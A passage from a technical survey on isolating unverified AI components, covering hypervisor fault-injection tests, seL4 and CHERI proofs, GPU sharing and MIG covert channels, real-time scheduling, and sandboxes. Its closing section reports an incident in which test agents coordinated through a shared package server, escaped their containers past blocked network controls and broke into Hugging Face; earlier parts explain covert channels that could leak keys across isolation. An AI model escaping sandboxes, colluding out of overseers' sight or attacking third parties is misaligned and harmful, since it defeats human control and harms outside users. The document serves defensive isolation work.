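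Evaluators can test isolation by hand, by fuzzing (sending the hypervisor many malformed requests) or by fault injection (deliberately corrupting the system's state and recording how far the damage spreads). Cesarano and colleagues found no tool that covered every isolation mechanism, and none that showed which certification requirement a given test satisfied. The standards set high-level requirements but give little guidance on what to test. Formal proof works, but it is expensive, and the standards require it only at the highest assurance levels. Cesarano and colleagues propose linking each mechanism to a requirement and each testing technique to a kind of evidence the standard accepts. They carry out the first step, linking mechanisms to requirements, for ISO 15408 (the Common Criteria), a general security standard. One of its requirements is that the developer state a maximum capacity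 for covert channels between partitions, through which two cooperating programs can pass information that the system is supposed to block.

Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, injected faults into Jailhouse, an open-source partitioning hypervisor. They ran Linux on one core of a small two-core board and FreeRTOS, a real-time operating system, on the other. During each one-minute test, they flipped random bits in the processor's registers as the hypervisor handled a request. They did this to one register every 100 calls in the milder tests and to several registers every 50 calls in the harsher ones.

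When Cinque and colleagues aimed the harsher faults at the Linux side, Jailhouse reported invalid arguments and did not set up the Linux partition, which they count as correct behaviour. When they aimed them at the FreeRTOS side, Jailhouse created a partition and reported it as running, but the partition did nothing until it was destroyed and recreated. In the milder tests on the FreeRTOS side, most runs were normal, but about 30% crashed the whole system, including Linux. In a few others, the FreeRTOS core stopped and Linux carried on, so the isolation held.

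Cinque and colleagues corrupted values that the hypervisor itself was using, so the 30% figure shows that an error inside the trusted computing base often spreads to every partition. It is not the rate at which a misbehaving component would crash its neighbour. The dead partition that Jailhouse listed as running may matter more in practice, because a supervisor that relied on that status would never switch to the conservative path. The pendulum rig avoids this problem by checking for fresh commands instead.

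Jailhouse also lacked the records of software planning and design that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, expects. Cinque and colleagues found none in public and concluded that somebody would have to write them from scratch. Commercial products such as PikeOS, which its makers develop to aircraft and car standards, do have these records.

### Isolation with a proof

The seL4 microkernel has a machine-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification says, whereas testing can only sample the ways a kernel might fail. The kernel is small enough for such a proof because it has roughly 10,000 lines of C and does little beyond managing memory mappings, scheduling programs and passing messages. The verified code therefore cannot crash or overrun a buffer. Further proofs show that the specification enforces access control. A program can change memory only if it holds a capability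 for it, a permission token that the kernel stores and the program cannot forge. In a system with fixed partitions, information also flows between partitions only where the configuration allows.

These are much stronger claims than any test can support, but they have conditions:

- The processor must behave as the proof's model of it does, so a Rowhammer bit flip in a page table falls outside the guarantee.
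- The proofs take the start-up code, some hand-written assembly and parts of the cache management on trust, and they cover a kernel running on one core.
- Any device that can copy memory must be trustworthy or sit behind a correctly configured IOMMU.
- The proof about information flow leaves out timing.

The proof also takes the configuration as given. If an integrator gives the unverified component a capability to write to the safe controller's memory, seL4 will allow those writes, as its specification requires.

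A page table can't separate two programs that share it, and an agent's plug-ins often run inside the agent's own process. CHERI, an extension to processor instruction sets, can separate programs within a process by replacing ordinary pointers with hardware capabilities. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) writes a capability as (*p*, *b*, *e*, *a*), where *p* is the permission, *b* and *e* are the start and end of a memory range, and *a* is the address it currently points to. A load succeeds only if *p* allows reading and *b* ≤ *a* < *e*. If a plug-in held a read-only capability with *b* = 1000 and *e* = 1100 in hexadecimal, it could read address 10FF but not 1100, and could write to neither. A program can derive a weaker capability from one it holds, but never a stronger one.

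Rousseau and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of what they call capability safety, which means that no untrusted program can exceed the authority of the capabilities it holds or break the invariants that trusted code has set up around it. The trusted computing base in capability systems is typically only the hardware and firmware, because the processor itself enforces the rules. Any trusted code that hands out capabilities still needs its own proof.

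The proof concerns a simplified machine, modelled loosely on a CHERI processor, whose entire state is its registers and memory. The machine has no devices or clock, so the theorem doesn't address direct memory access or timing. The theorem also allows the machine to stop with an error or run forever, so it doesn't guarantee that the neighbour stays available.

*Cerisier* also covers attestation. In its leading example, a client sends a calculation through an untrusted program to an isolated one, and accepts the answer only if it comes with an attestation of which code produced it. The proof shows that any answer the client accepts is correct, but it relies on a separate proof that the attested code computes the right answer. Such proofs rarely exist for neural networks.

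CHERI's guarantees also depend on the hardware working correctly. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, used an emulator to flip bits in capabilities and to skip the processor's checks. One or two precisely placed faults were enough for each of four standard attacks, including a buffer overflow and a takeover of the program's control flow. CHERI's designers exclude physical faults from the threats they address, so this does not contradict their claims. Faults are also much easier to place in an emulator than on a real chip, and the same attacks need no fault at all on a processor without CHERI. But software can flip bits in memory through Rowhammer, and Schreyer recommends error-correcting memory and authentication codes for the capabilities themselves.

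### Three ways to share a GPU

The two hypervisor studies are from 2022 and cover processors. Much of the newer evidence on isolation comes from GPUs, which run large models and which operators have a strong financial reason to share among several programs.

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns running, with a hardware scheduler giving each a slice of time. Each program has its own address space and page tables. The page tables are stored in the GPU's memory, which allowed Lin and colleagues to corrupt them. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a side-channel attack that exploits this kind of time-sliced scheduling. In a side channel, unlike a covert channel, the program leaks information unintentionally.

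NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets multiple programs run on a GPU at the same time. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes it as a software layer that merges their contexts into one. On recent GPUs, each program still has its own address space, but all of them share the level-2 cache (a large cache serving the whole chip) and the memory system. MPS makes better use of the chip, but it isn't meant to isolate untrusted programs from each other.

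Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020 with the A100, divides the hardware itself into separate instances, up to seven on the A100. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), each instance has its own compute units, slices of the level-2 cache, memory controllers, memory channels, and ports on the switch that connects them. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that one instance cannot push another's data out of the cache. The division also removes much of the delay that workloads cause each other when they compete for memory bandwidth.

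However, *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) explains that instances come only in fixed sizes, so a job that needs five of an A100's seven compute slices and 25 gigabytes of memory has to take all seven slices and 40 gigabytes. Changing the sizes typically means clearing every job off the GPU, and the change itself took 100 to 120 seconds in the paper's tests. An operator who wants to shrink the share of a component that has just lost its certificate would have to interrupt the trusted programs next to it, so it is better to fix the sizes in advance and move components between instances.

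### What leaks between MIG instances

MIG separates the contents of memory, but the instances still share some hardware. Several research groups have found that one instance can detect activity in another through small changes in timing.

Gu and colleagues found such a leak in the level-2 cache that MIG divides. Programs use memory barriers to ensure that earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, a barrier in one instance slightly slows a certain kind of read in the others. Starting work on these GPUs triggers barriers, so a program in another instance can detect when work starts. Language models start work in recognisable patterns, from which they identified the running model and estimated the lengths of its input and output. The length estimates assume that the model handles one request at a time. The leak also worked as a covert channel, and still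 carried about 770 to 1,300 bits per second when one or two other workloads added noise. On the older Ampere GPUs, only the covert channel worked, because starting work does not trigger barriers.

*PAGE404* reports a faster channel on a newer design, NVIDIA's GH200. The GH200 joins a 72-core Arm processor to a GPU so closely that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each 2-megabyte region of that memory. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves the 64 kilobytes used most recently into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

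Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out that the GPU has 256 of these counters and that all MIG instances share them. If one instance uses many stretches of memory, it can displace a counter that another relies on. The other instance can then detect that its data did not move when it should have. The driver creates a second leak because it handles these moves in the same queue as other requests. When one instance keeps the driver busy, the other instances' data takes longer to move.

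They tested both leaks between separate MIG instances, each in its own container, with one driver serving both containers. The attacking program had only an ordinary user's privileges. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software would give each tenant its own driver, but it does not support Arm processors, so this was the strictest separation available on the machine.

| Leak | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counters | Covert channel | 8,500 bits per second at 1.5% error; 15,500 at about 5% |
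| Shared counters | Telling ten GPU programs apart | 94% accuracy |
| Busy driver | Covert channel | 8,100 bits per second at 4% error, in about half of runs |
| Busy driver | Telling 20 language models apart | Up to 94% accuracy |
| Busy driver | Telling processor benchmarks apart | Up to 89% accuracy |
| Busy driver | Estimating the tokens one model processed | Off by 4.6 tokens on average |

The 94% accuracy for the ten GPU programs depends on Nazaraliyev and colleagues having altered them to use the processor's memory, because a program that keeps its data in GPU memory would not touch the counters. They also chose from a known list of ten, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The leak through the driver is more general, since it doesn't need altered programs and can be used to identify workloads that never use the GPU. It also carried over to other machines to some extent.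 A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 identified the model running on another provider's GH200 72% of the time, against 5% for guessing. The token estimates are weaker evidence, since they come from 20 short prompts sent one at a time to a single small model.

None of this lets one instance read another's memory. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the findings a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, the connection between the chips. The researchers answer that the attack does not need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is reasonable for the side channel, which mostly reveals what kind of program is running, but much less convincing for the covert channel, because the sender chooses what to send.

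The covert channel is the greater danger for an operator running an unverified component. Suppose the component can read a secret but has no network access, while a cooperating program in another instance does. At 8,500 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 30 milliseconds, ignoring errors. Sending the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than four years. MIG is therefore still useful against bulk theft through this channel, but it can't prevent the theft of a key.

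NVIDIA could close the counter leak by giving each instance its own counters, as MIG already does for cache and memory. Separate drivers would help with the other leak, although Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays might move to the software that coordinates the drivers. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that stronger isolation in its newer Blackwell GPUs weakens the barrier leak's signal, but gave no details of a plan for the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues suggest that a customer could pay for a second instance and issue random barriers from it as noise, or spend engineering time combining many short pieces of work into fewer long ones.

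An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping secrets away from unverified components or running those components on a separate machine. A second GPU in the same machine may not be enough, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect some interference through the driver even when the hardware is separate.

### Four properties compared

The table assumes that the configuration is correct and that the IOMMU is on.

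| Mechanism | No unauthorised write | No unauthorised read | No leak through timing | No crash of the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processes | Holds unless the kernel or a driver has an exploitable bug | Same as for writes | No | Only while the shared kernel keeps running |
| Partitioning hypervisor | Holds unless the hypervisor has an exploitable bug | Usually, though a safety certificate may not cover it | Not without special measures | Only while the hypervisor keeps running; tests on Jailhouse found failures that spread |
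| seL4 | Proved, if the hardware, start-up code and devices behave | Proved for fixed partitions, on the same conditions | Outside the proof | Proved that the verified kernel code does not crash |
| CHERI | Proved on a model machine; one or two physical faults can defeat it | Same as for writes | Outside the proof | Outside the proof |
| GPU time-sharing | Broken by Rowhammer on one workstation GPU | Same as for writes | No | Partly; all programs share the driver and the chip |
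| MPS | Depends on the same GPU page tables as time-sharing | Same as for writes | No | Weaker than MIG |
| MIG | Separate memory in hardware, with a shared driver | Same as for writes | No, on the GPUs tested | Stronger than MPS, but a driver crash can affect every instance |

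## Low-priority queues and guaranteed time for critical work

A component with separate memory can still delay other programs. The simplest way to limit its processor time is to give it a low priority. The scheduler, which chooses what each processor core runs next, then runs the component only when no higher-priority program is ready, and interrupts it as soon as one is. If the programs share nothing but that core, the component slows the important ones very little.

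The protection fails when the component holds a resource that the scheduler cannot take back. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025) covers methods for non-preemptive accelerators, where a job that has started runs to completion even if more urgent work is waiting. Copies between processor memory and GPU memory are also non-preemptive, and *RTGPU* (2025) identifies them as a main cause of unpredictable delay.

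### How long a critical task can wait

Real-time engineers calculate the longest delay with the response-time equation:

*R* = *C* + *B* + Σⱼ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ × *C*ⱼ

- *R* is the task's worst-case response time, from the moment it becomes ready until it finishes.
- *C* is the longest processing time the task itself needs.
- *B* is the blocking time, the longest that a lower-priority program can make the task wait by holding something it needs.
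- The sum covers every higher-priority task *j*. *T*ⱼ is the shortest interval between two starts of that task, and *C*ⱼ is its longest processing time.
- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up, so ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ is the number of times task *j* can start while the first task is unfinished.

*R* appears on both sides, so the engineer starts with *R* = *C* + *B* and puts each new value of *R* back into the right-hand side until it stops changing. The task is safe if the final *R* is no longer than its deadline.

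For example, suppose a safety task needs 2 ms every 10 ms and a control task needs 3 ms every 20 ms, each with a deadline at the end of its period. The unverified component has the lowest priority, but both tasks need an accelerator that the component can hold for 6 ms without interruption. The safety task has the highest priority, so its worst-case response time is *R* = 2 + 6 = 8 ms. For the control task, the first estimate is 3 + 6 = 9 ms. The safety task can start once in that time, which raises the estimate to 11 ms. It can start twice in 11 ms, which gives 3 + 6 + 2 × 2 = 13 ms, and another round gives 13 ms again. Both tasks meet their deadlines.

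If the component can hold the accelerator for 9 ms, the safety task needs 2 + 9 = 11 ms and misses its deadline. The control task would still finish in 16 ms. The safety task fails first, despite having the highest priority, because it has the least time to spare. Lowering the component's priority would not help, since it is already the lowest.

The calculation assumes that the component delays the safety task at most once per run. If the safety task used the accelerator twice and gave up the processor in between, the component could start a second job in the gap, and the response time would be 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 ms.

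The calculation also needs a reliable figure for the hold, which nobody has established for an unverified component. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, asks how low-assurance software, which might contain an infinite loop, can have a highly assured time limit. In the avionics systems he studied, the operating system enforces the limit while the program runs, which works on a processor because a timer can interrupt any program. On a non-preemptive accelerator, the runtime has to limit each job before submitting it or be ready to reset the device.

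### Shortening the hold

A trusted program can split the component's accelerator jobs into smaller pieces. Splitting a 6 ms job into three 2 ms pieces would reduce the response times in the example to 4 and 7 ms, plus some overhead for the extra starts. The splitting has to happen outside the component, because the component may submit jobs that are longer than declared. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safe upper limit for the total time of a GPU task from a graph of its parts and their dependencies. For an untrusted component, somebody would also have to check that the submitted work matches the graph.

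A hosted model service can interrupt low-priority work while it is running on the GPU. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent runs on about 8,000 GPUs. The system places offline jobs, such as batch document processing, on the same GPUs as online models that answer users. When an online request arrives, Valve disables the channels through which the GPU receives the offline job's work. The GPU saves the job's state and stops running it within 1 ms. Older methods wait for the offline job to finish a model layer or a whole iteration, which can take tens of milliseconds, or hundreds when the job is reading a long prompt.

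An online model pauses briefly between output tokens, and restarting the offline job in each pause would cause constant switching. Valve therefore restarts the offline job only after the online model has been idle for twice the longest pause it has measured, so each online request interrupts the offline job at most once.

Liu and colleagues replayed ten pairs of online and offline production workloads on a test cluster. The wait for the first token grew by less than 5%, and the time for each later token by less than 2%. In production, the GPUs spent an average of 34.6% of their time on offline work over one week, which saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs.

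A 1 ms hold would reduce the response times in the example to 3 and 6 ms. But Liu and colleagues measured their figure on data-centre machines and did not prove that it holds in the worst case, so it suits a chat service better than a braking system. Valve also addresses only delay. Online and offline jobs share a pool of GPU memory, so an operator would need other reasons to trust the offline job near private data.

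### Delays that priorities do not control

A lock can make a high-priority task wait for lower-priority ones, a problem called priority inversion. Suppose the component holds a lock on a shared log and needs another 0.5 ms to finish with it. The safety task needs the log, so it waits. The control task, which ranks between the two, doesn't need the log but interrupts the component and runs for 3 ms. The safety task then waits 3.5 ms in total, and other middle-priority tasks could extend the wait. This kind of priority inversion caused repeated resets of the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997.

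Priority inheritance brings the wait back down to 0.5 ms. While the component holds the lock, it runs at the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. This is risky with an unverified component, because untrusted code then runs at the highest priority, and if it never releases the lock, the safety task never runs. A better design has the component send messages to a trusted program that owns the log, so the component never holds a lock that critical work needs.

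**Memory bandwidth.** A component on its own core can saturate the memory bus and slow the critical tasks. This increases *C* but not *B* in the equation, so values of *C* measured on an otherwise idle machine are too low. If contention doubled both processing times in the example, the safety task would finish in 4 + 6 = 10 ms and the control task in 6 + 6 + 2 × 4 = 20 ms, each exactly at its deadline.

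Bandwidth reservation gives each core an allowance of memory accesses per short period, often a millisecond. A hardware counter tracks the accesses, and the system pauses a core that has used up its allowance until the next period begins. The allowances have to add up to the bandwidth the memory can deliver under the worst access pattern. This is well below peak bandwidth, so some goes unused. On boards such as NVIDIA's Jetson, where the processor and GPU share one memory, counters on the processor's cores miss the GPU's accesses, so the GPU's traffic is unregulated.

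The AI component can push a critical task's data out of the shared cache, so the task has to fetch it from main memory again. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for each program, but each program then has less cache and may run more slowly, even when the others are idle.

Devices interrupt the processor regardless of which task is running, so a low-priority component can still delay critical work. If the component's network connection causes 20,000 interrupts a second and each takes 10 microseconds, they use 20% of the core. They act like another high-priority task and raise the safety task's response time from 8 to 10 ms, which leaves it no spare time. The system can send those interrupts to a core that runs no critical work, or it can give their handling an execution budget, which is a fixed amount of time per period. Once that time is used up, further handling waits.

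If the accelerator serves requests in order of arrival and the unverified component has ten 6 ms jobs queued, the safety task waits up to 60 ms. Limiting the component to one outstanding job cuts the wait to at most 6 ms, as long as critical requests have their own queue, which the accelerator serves first.

Language-model servers process several requests together in a batch, so a long request slows down the others in its batch. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured this slowdown for a request with a context of 10,000 tokens. Adding one request with 128,000 tokens to the batch increased the time per output token by 38.3%, and adding two increased it by 79.7%. Moving the short request to the front of the queue doesn't help once it shares a batch with long ones. The operator has to limit the context lengths that the server may batch with critical requests, or run the critical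 requests on a separate server.

### Measurements on shared GPUs

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* tested how well NVIDIA's GPU-sharing methods protect one neural network's performance from another running on the same GPU. It used a data-centre A100 and two small embedded boards, the Jetson Orin Nano and Orin AGX. The workloads were six image classifiers, each processing one image at a time.

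The researchers first found the highest rate at which each network, running alone, finished every image on time. They repeated this for a MIG instance with three of the A100's seven compute slices, and for four of the Orin Nano's eight compute units. The Jetson boards don't support MIG, so the researchers divided the Nano with Green Contexts, a software feature that reserves compute units for a program but doesn't separate memory.

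| Images per second | A100, whole | A100, MIG instance | Orin Nano, whole | Orin Nano, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 | 58 | 35 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 127 | 70 |
| ViT B 16 | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ViT L 32 | 55 | 55 | 42 | 24 |

With the smaller share, the networks lost 0–20% of their speed on the A100 and 38–45% on the Nano. Two equal MIG instances also leave one of the A100's seven slices unused.

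The researchers then ran two copies of the same network. They kept one at its maximum rate, sped up the other from one image per second, and counted how often the first finished late. With the medium-sized networks on the A100, ordinary sharing caused the most late results, MPS caused fewer, and MIG kept them close to zero. With the largest networks, some results were late even under MIG once the second copy ran fast enough. The smallest networks rarely ran late under any method, probably because they left much of the GPU idle.

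Green Contexts did not isolate the two copies on the Orin Nano. Running together, they pushed the board close to its power limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU's clock dropped at times to roughly half its maximum speed. The networks were slowing each other through the shared power supply, which partitioning the compute units cannot prevent. The researchers repeated the test on the Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit, with the same four compute units per network and the clock fixed at the Nano's maximum of 1.02 gigahertz. Late results became far rarer, and the isolation was close to what MIG achieved on the A100. Engineers who rely on such measurements should therefore take them at a clock speed the board can sustain with every program running.

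The maximum rates also don't guarantee that every deadline will be met. Each is based on three final batches of 1,000 images with no late results. By the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures, that supports a miss rate below about 1 in 1,000 at best. At 52 images per second, that could still mean a late result every 19 seconds.

### Fixed time slots

ARINC 653, an avionics standard, schedules partitions by a fixed timetable instead of letting them compete for the processor. The timetable covers a period called the major frame and then repeats, and each partition runs only in its own slots. The component cannot delay a critical task by staying busy, because its slot ends at a fixed time.

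Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) examined ten schedulers in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*. The tenth gives each program its own core, and they worked out how the other nine would handle the same small workload on one core. The workload has a real-time program that needs 3 ms every 10 ms, an input program that needs 1 ms whenever data arrives, and two background programs that always have work. Under Xen's ARINC 653 scheduler, the core was idle for 4 of 20 ms because no other program may use a slot whose owner has finished. One input arrived just after the input program's slot had closed and waited 8 ms.

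In return, the slots limited the delay caused by a fault better than priorities did. When the real-time program needed 8 ms instead of 3, the first input still waited only 2 ms under ARINC 653. Under the priority scheduler of another hypervisor, ACRN, its wait grew from 1 ms to 6 ms. Priorities protect a program only from those below it, which will matter if an operator raises a component's priority after certification. Mignerey and colleagues derived these schedules from source code rather than measuring them on hardware, and they did not account for contention for memory and cache.

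A job on the accelerator keeps running when the component's processor slot ends, so a 6 ms job started just before the end would run into the next program's slot. The runtime therefore has to refuse any job that cannot finish in time, which can waste a good deal of capacity. In the earlier example, suppose a 20 ms frame runs the safety task from 0 to 2 ms and from 10 to 12 ms, and the control task from 2 to 5 ms. The component gets slots of 5 and 8 ms, but only the longer one can fit a 6 ms job. It uses 6 of the 13 ms available, whereas under priorities it could use them all. Splitting the control task into two slots of 1.5 ms would leave two gaps of 6.5 ms, each long enough for a job, so much of the waste depends on how well the integrator builds the timetable.

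An execution budget wastes less processor time. Xen's real-time scheduler, RTDS, gives each program a budget per period and can offer unused time to others at a lower priority. It contained the same 8 ms fault and left no idle time. In September 2026 its developers added a check that rejects reservations that total more than the machine's capacity, though release 4.22.0 from July doesn't include it. According to Mignerey and colleagues, passing the check is necessary but doesn't prove that every program will meet its deadlines.

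### Mixed-criticality scheduling

The processing times in these calculations are usually higher than a program ever needs in practice. Vestal obtained data from three avionics systems, whose enforced time limits averaged 21%, 72% and 34% above the longest times in testing. The limits added up to 93%, 80% and 93% of the processor's time, but the longest measured times added up to only 80%, 57% and 59%. Fixed slots would leave the processor idle for the difference. With priorities, less important programs can use that time as it arises, but the engineer can't promise it to any of them in advance.

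Vestal proposes giving each task several processing-time estimates, each with a different level of confidence, and checking whether each task meets its deadline using estimates as strict as its importance requires. In his example, a moderately important task runs every 2 ms and needs 1 ms by ordinary analysis but 2 ms by the strictest. A more important task runs every 4 ms and needs 1 ms by either. The usual rule gives the first task higher priority because its deadline is shorter. By the strictest estimates, that task then uses all the processor's time, and the more important task misses its deadline. If the more important task has priority instead, it finishes in 1 ms by the strictest estimates and the other finishes in 2 ms by the ordinary ones, so both meet their deadlines.

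On the three avionics workloads, the best of Vestal's methods left room for 11%, 42% and 59% more work than the traditional analysis. The two larger gains depended on cutting long, important tasks into short slices so they could run at a higher priority. He had to guess which figures belonged to which level of confidence, and he calls the results suggestive but not conclusive.

Later researchers added a mode switch to this model. *WMC 2022 Proceedings* (2022) describes a system that starts with guarantees for every task. If a highly critical task exceeds its ordinary time, the system gives the highly critical tasks more time and withdraws all guarantees from the rest. Critics object that this abandons the less critical tasks. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) argues that when one critical task overruns, the others are very unlikely to overrun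 at the same time, and plans for an expected number of simultaneous overruns instead. *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees* (2016) keeps the less critical tasks running as often as before, but with less time for each run.

An operator would usually want to drop an unverified component during an overload. Deciding what counts as critical is harder. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, complain that researchers use "criticality" for several different things. Here, an important job can depend on a program that the operator has little reason to trust. The rover can't steer without its unverified network, so the operator should give the network a time budget based on the importance of steering, and keep the independent check because the network is unverified.

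*Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) reviews research on the subject in 114 pages, but little of that research has reached open-source hypervisors. None of the ten schedulers that Mignerey and colleagues examined records how critical a program is or supports a mode switch. An integrator who wants this behaviour has to build it from slots, budgets and priorities.

### Starvation and missing evidence

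A component with the lowest priority may hardly run. In the same workload under ACRN's priority scheduler, one of the two background programs got no CPU time in 20 ms, because the other had equal priority and never gave up the core.

Hosted services interrupt low-priority work often enough that it matters whether the work resumes or restarts afterwards. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed a week of traffic to services on 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group to see how much idle GPU time other jobs could borrow. If a service lent out its GPU after 60 seconds without a request, it would take the GPU back about 99 times a day, and the median loan would last 62 seconds. A batch request can run for minutes, so one that restarts from the beginning after each interruption may never finish. In a trial on one eight-GPU machine, pausing and resuming requests produced 22% more output than restarting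 them for the same borrowed GPU time, though Shi and colleagues ran each policy only once, for four hours.

When a component running in shadow loses running time, it also produces less evidence for its certification. If it completes 50 trials a day, a certifier who wants 30,000 independent clean trials will wait 600 days.

The trials that finish are also a biased sample. The component runs when the critical tasks leave time for it, which tends to be when little is happening. On a vehicle, a crowded scene may keep the safety task busy when the component's output would be most informative. The log could contain thousands of correct outputs from empty roads and hardly any outputs, right or wrong, from difficult moments, so a failure rate calculated from it would be too low.

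The operator can reserve a little processor time for the component so that it always makes some progress. In the example, giving it 1 ms every 10 ms, even ahead of both critical tasks, would raise their response times to 9 and 15 ms, and both would still meet their deadlines. The log should also record every input that the component missed or answered late, so that the certifier can see which conditions the trial did not cover. The operator can replay those inputs later on a separate machine to check whether the component would have answered correctly, but its timing on the live system still needs a test under full load.

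## Sandboxes and the control of files, networks and tools

A component confined to its own memory and its share of processor time can still do damage if other software carries out its requests. An ordinary program can reach the disk or the network only through an operating system, a virtual device or a tool, and a sandbox controls which of its requests go ahead. How well the sandbox works depends on how much code handles the requests, because any of it may contain a bug, and on what the permitted requests can do.

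### One file write and one web request

Suppose an agent is allowed to write to a folder called "work" and fetch pages from one server. It adds a line to a file in that folder and then requests a page.

In a container, the agent runs as an ordinary process, but the host's kernel lets it see only some of the machine's files, programs and network connections. To open a file, the agent makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A filter called seccomp checks the type of call and its numerical arguments, and rejects any type the operator hasn't allowed. The filter can't check the file's name, which is stored in the agent's memory, so the operator must set rules about folders with another mechanism, such as Linux's Landlock. The kernel also handles writing to files and sending web requests, with the web requests subject to the host's firewall. The agent shares this kernel with the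 host and every other container, so a bug in the kernel code that handles any permitted call could give the agent control of the machine.

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. When the agent opens the file, gVisor intercepts the call, finds the file in its own records, and asks the host only for the basic operations it needs. It builds the network packets for the web request with its own code as well. gVisor runs behind a strict seccomp filter, so an attacker who takes it over can still make only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. The operator has to trust gVisor, that filter and the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier work that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

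Firecracker, from Amazon, gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. When the workload adds a line to a file, that kernel determines where the line belongs on a virtual disk, and the Firecracker process on the host writes the data to a disk image. Web requests leave through a virtual network card. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, so an attacker inside the virtual machine has little code to attack. The operator still has to trust those devices, the hypervisor code in the host's kernel, and the processor. The host receives disk blocks rather than file names, so it can't enforce a rule about one folder, and the operator has to leave forbidden files off the disk image.

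A WebAssembly module makes no system calls. As in McCann's purity scheme, it can act only through functions that its host program supplies. To write the line, the module calls one of these functions with a handle for the "work" folder, which the host program opened in advance. The WebAssembly runtime checks the handle and the path, then makes the system call. The module can request the page only if the host program supplies a function for web requests, and that function can check the address. The operator has to trust the runtime, including the compiler that keeps the module inside its own memory, and the host's kernel. WebAssembly suits a single plug-in better than a whole agent, because many agents need a shell and ordinary Python packages, which often don't run as WebAssembly.

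Containers add little overhead. In a 2026 test by Abdollahi and colleagues, two processes in separate containers exchanged data at a speed within 13% of normal. The best-known figures for gVisor, Firecracker and WebAssembly are older and measure different things. Young and colleagues found in 2019 that gVisor made simple system calls 2.2 times slower and file opens 216 times slower, though its developers have since reworked how it opens files. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that a virtual machine starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. Jangda and colleagues found in 2019 that standard test programs ran 45–55% slower on average as WebAssembly in a browser than as native code.

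### Harm through permitted channels

A sandbox with no bugs can still let a component do great harm. If an agent holds a cloud administrator's key and may contact the cloud provider, it can delete every server the company rents. An agent allowed to contact only one machine can reach the whole internet if that machine is an open proxy, which forwards requests anywhere. Agents that the operator meant to keep apart can also exchange messages through a shared server that accepts files.

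Much of this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They ran in containers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that could reach the internet. Until early July, many workloads shared a credential for this server.

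The package server did not effectively isolate agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used it as a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents needed only their package installation permissions to post, and as METR understands it, the server's software isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating.

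The agents crossed the boundary to the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server. On 9 July, two agents separately took over the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, even though the container had already failed, but the agent got out through the package server instead. Agents later used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets.

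OpenAI had already tried to repair the server. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. After heavy agent activity brought the server down on 4 July, engineers removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July with the agents still sharing a server they could write to, and the next day they had a new message board.

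OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It has added separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster, so that one failure should not open a path out. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes mandatory monitoring of the models' written reasoning during tool-using tests and reinforcement learning, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But its researchers improved them with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for a different kind of attack. METR did not assess the planned fixes.

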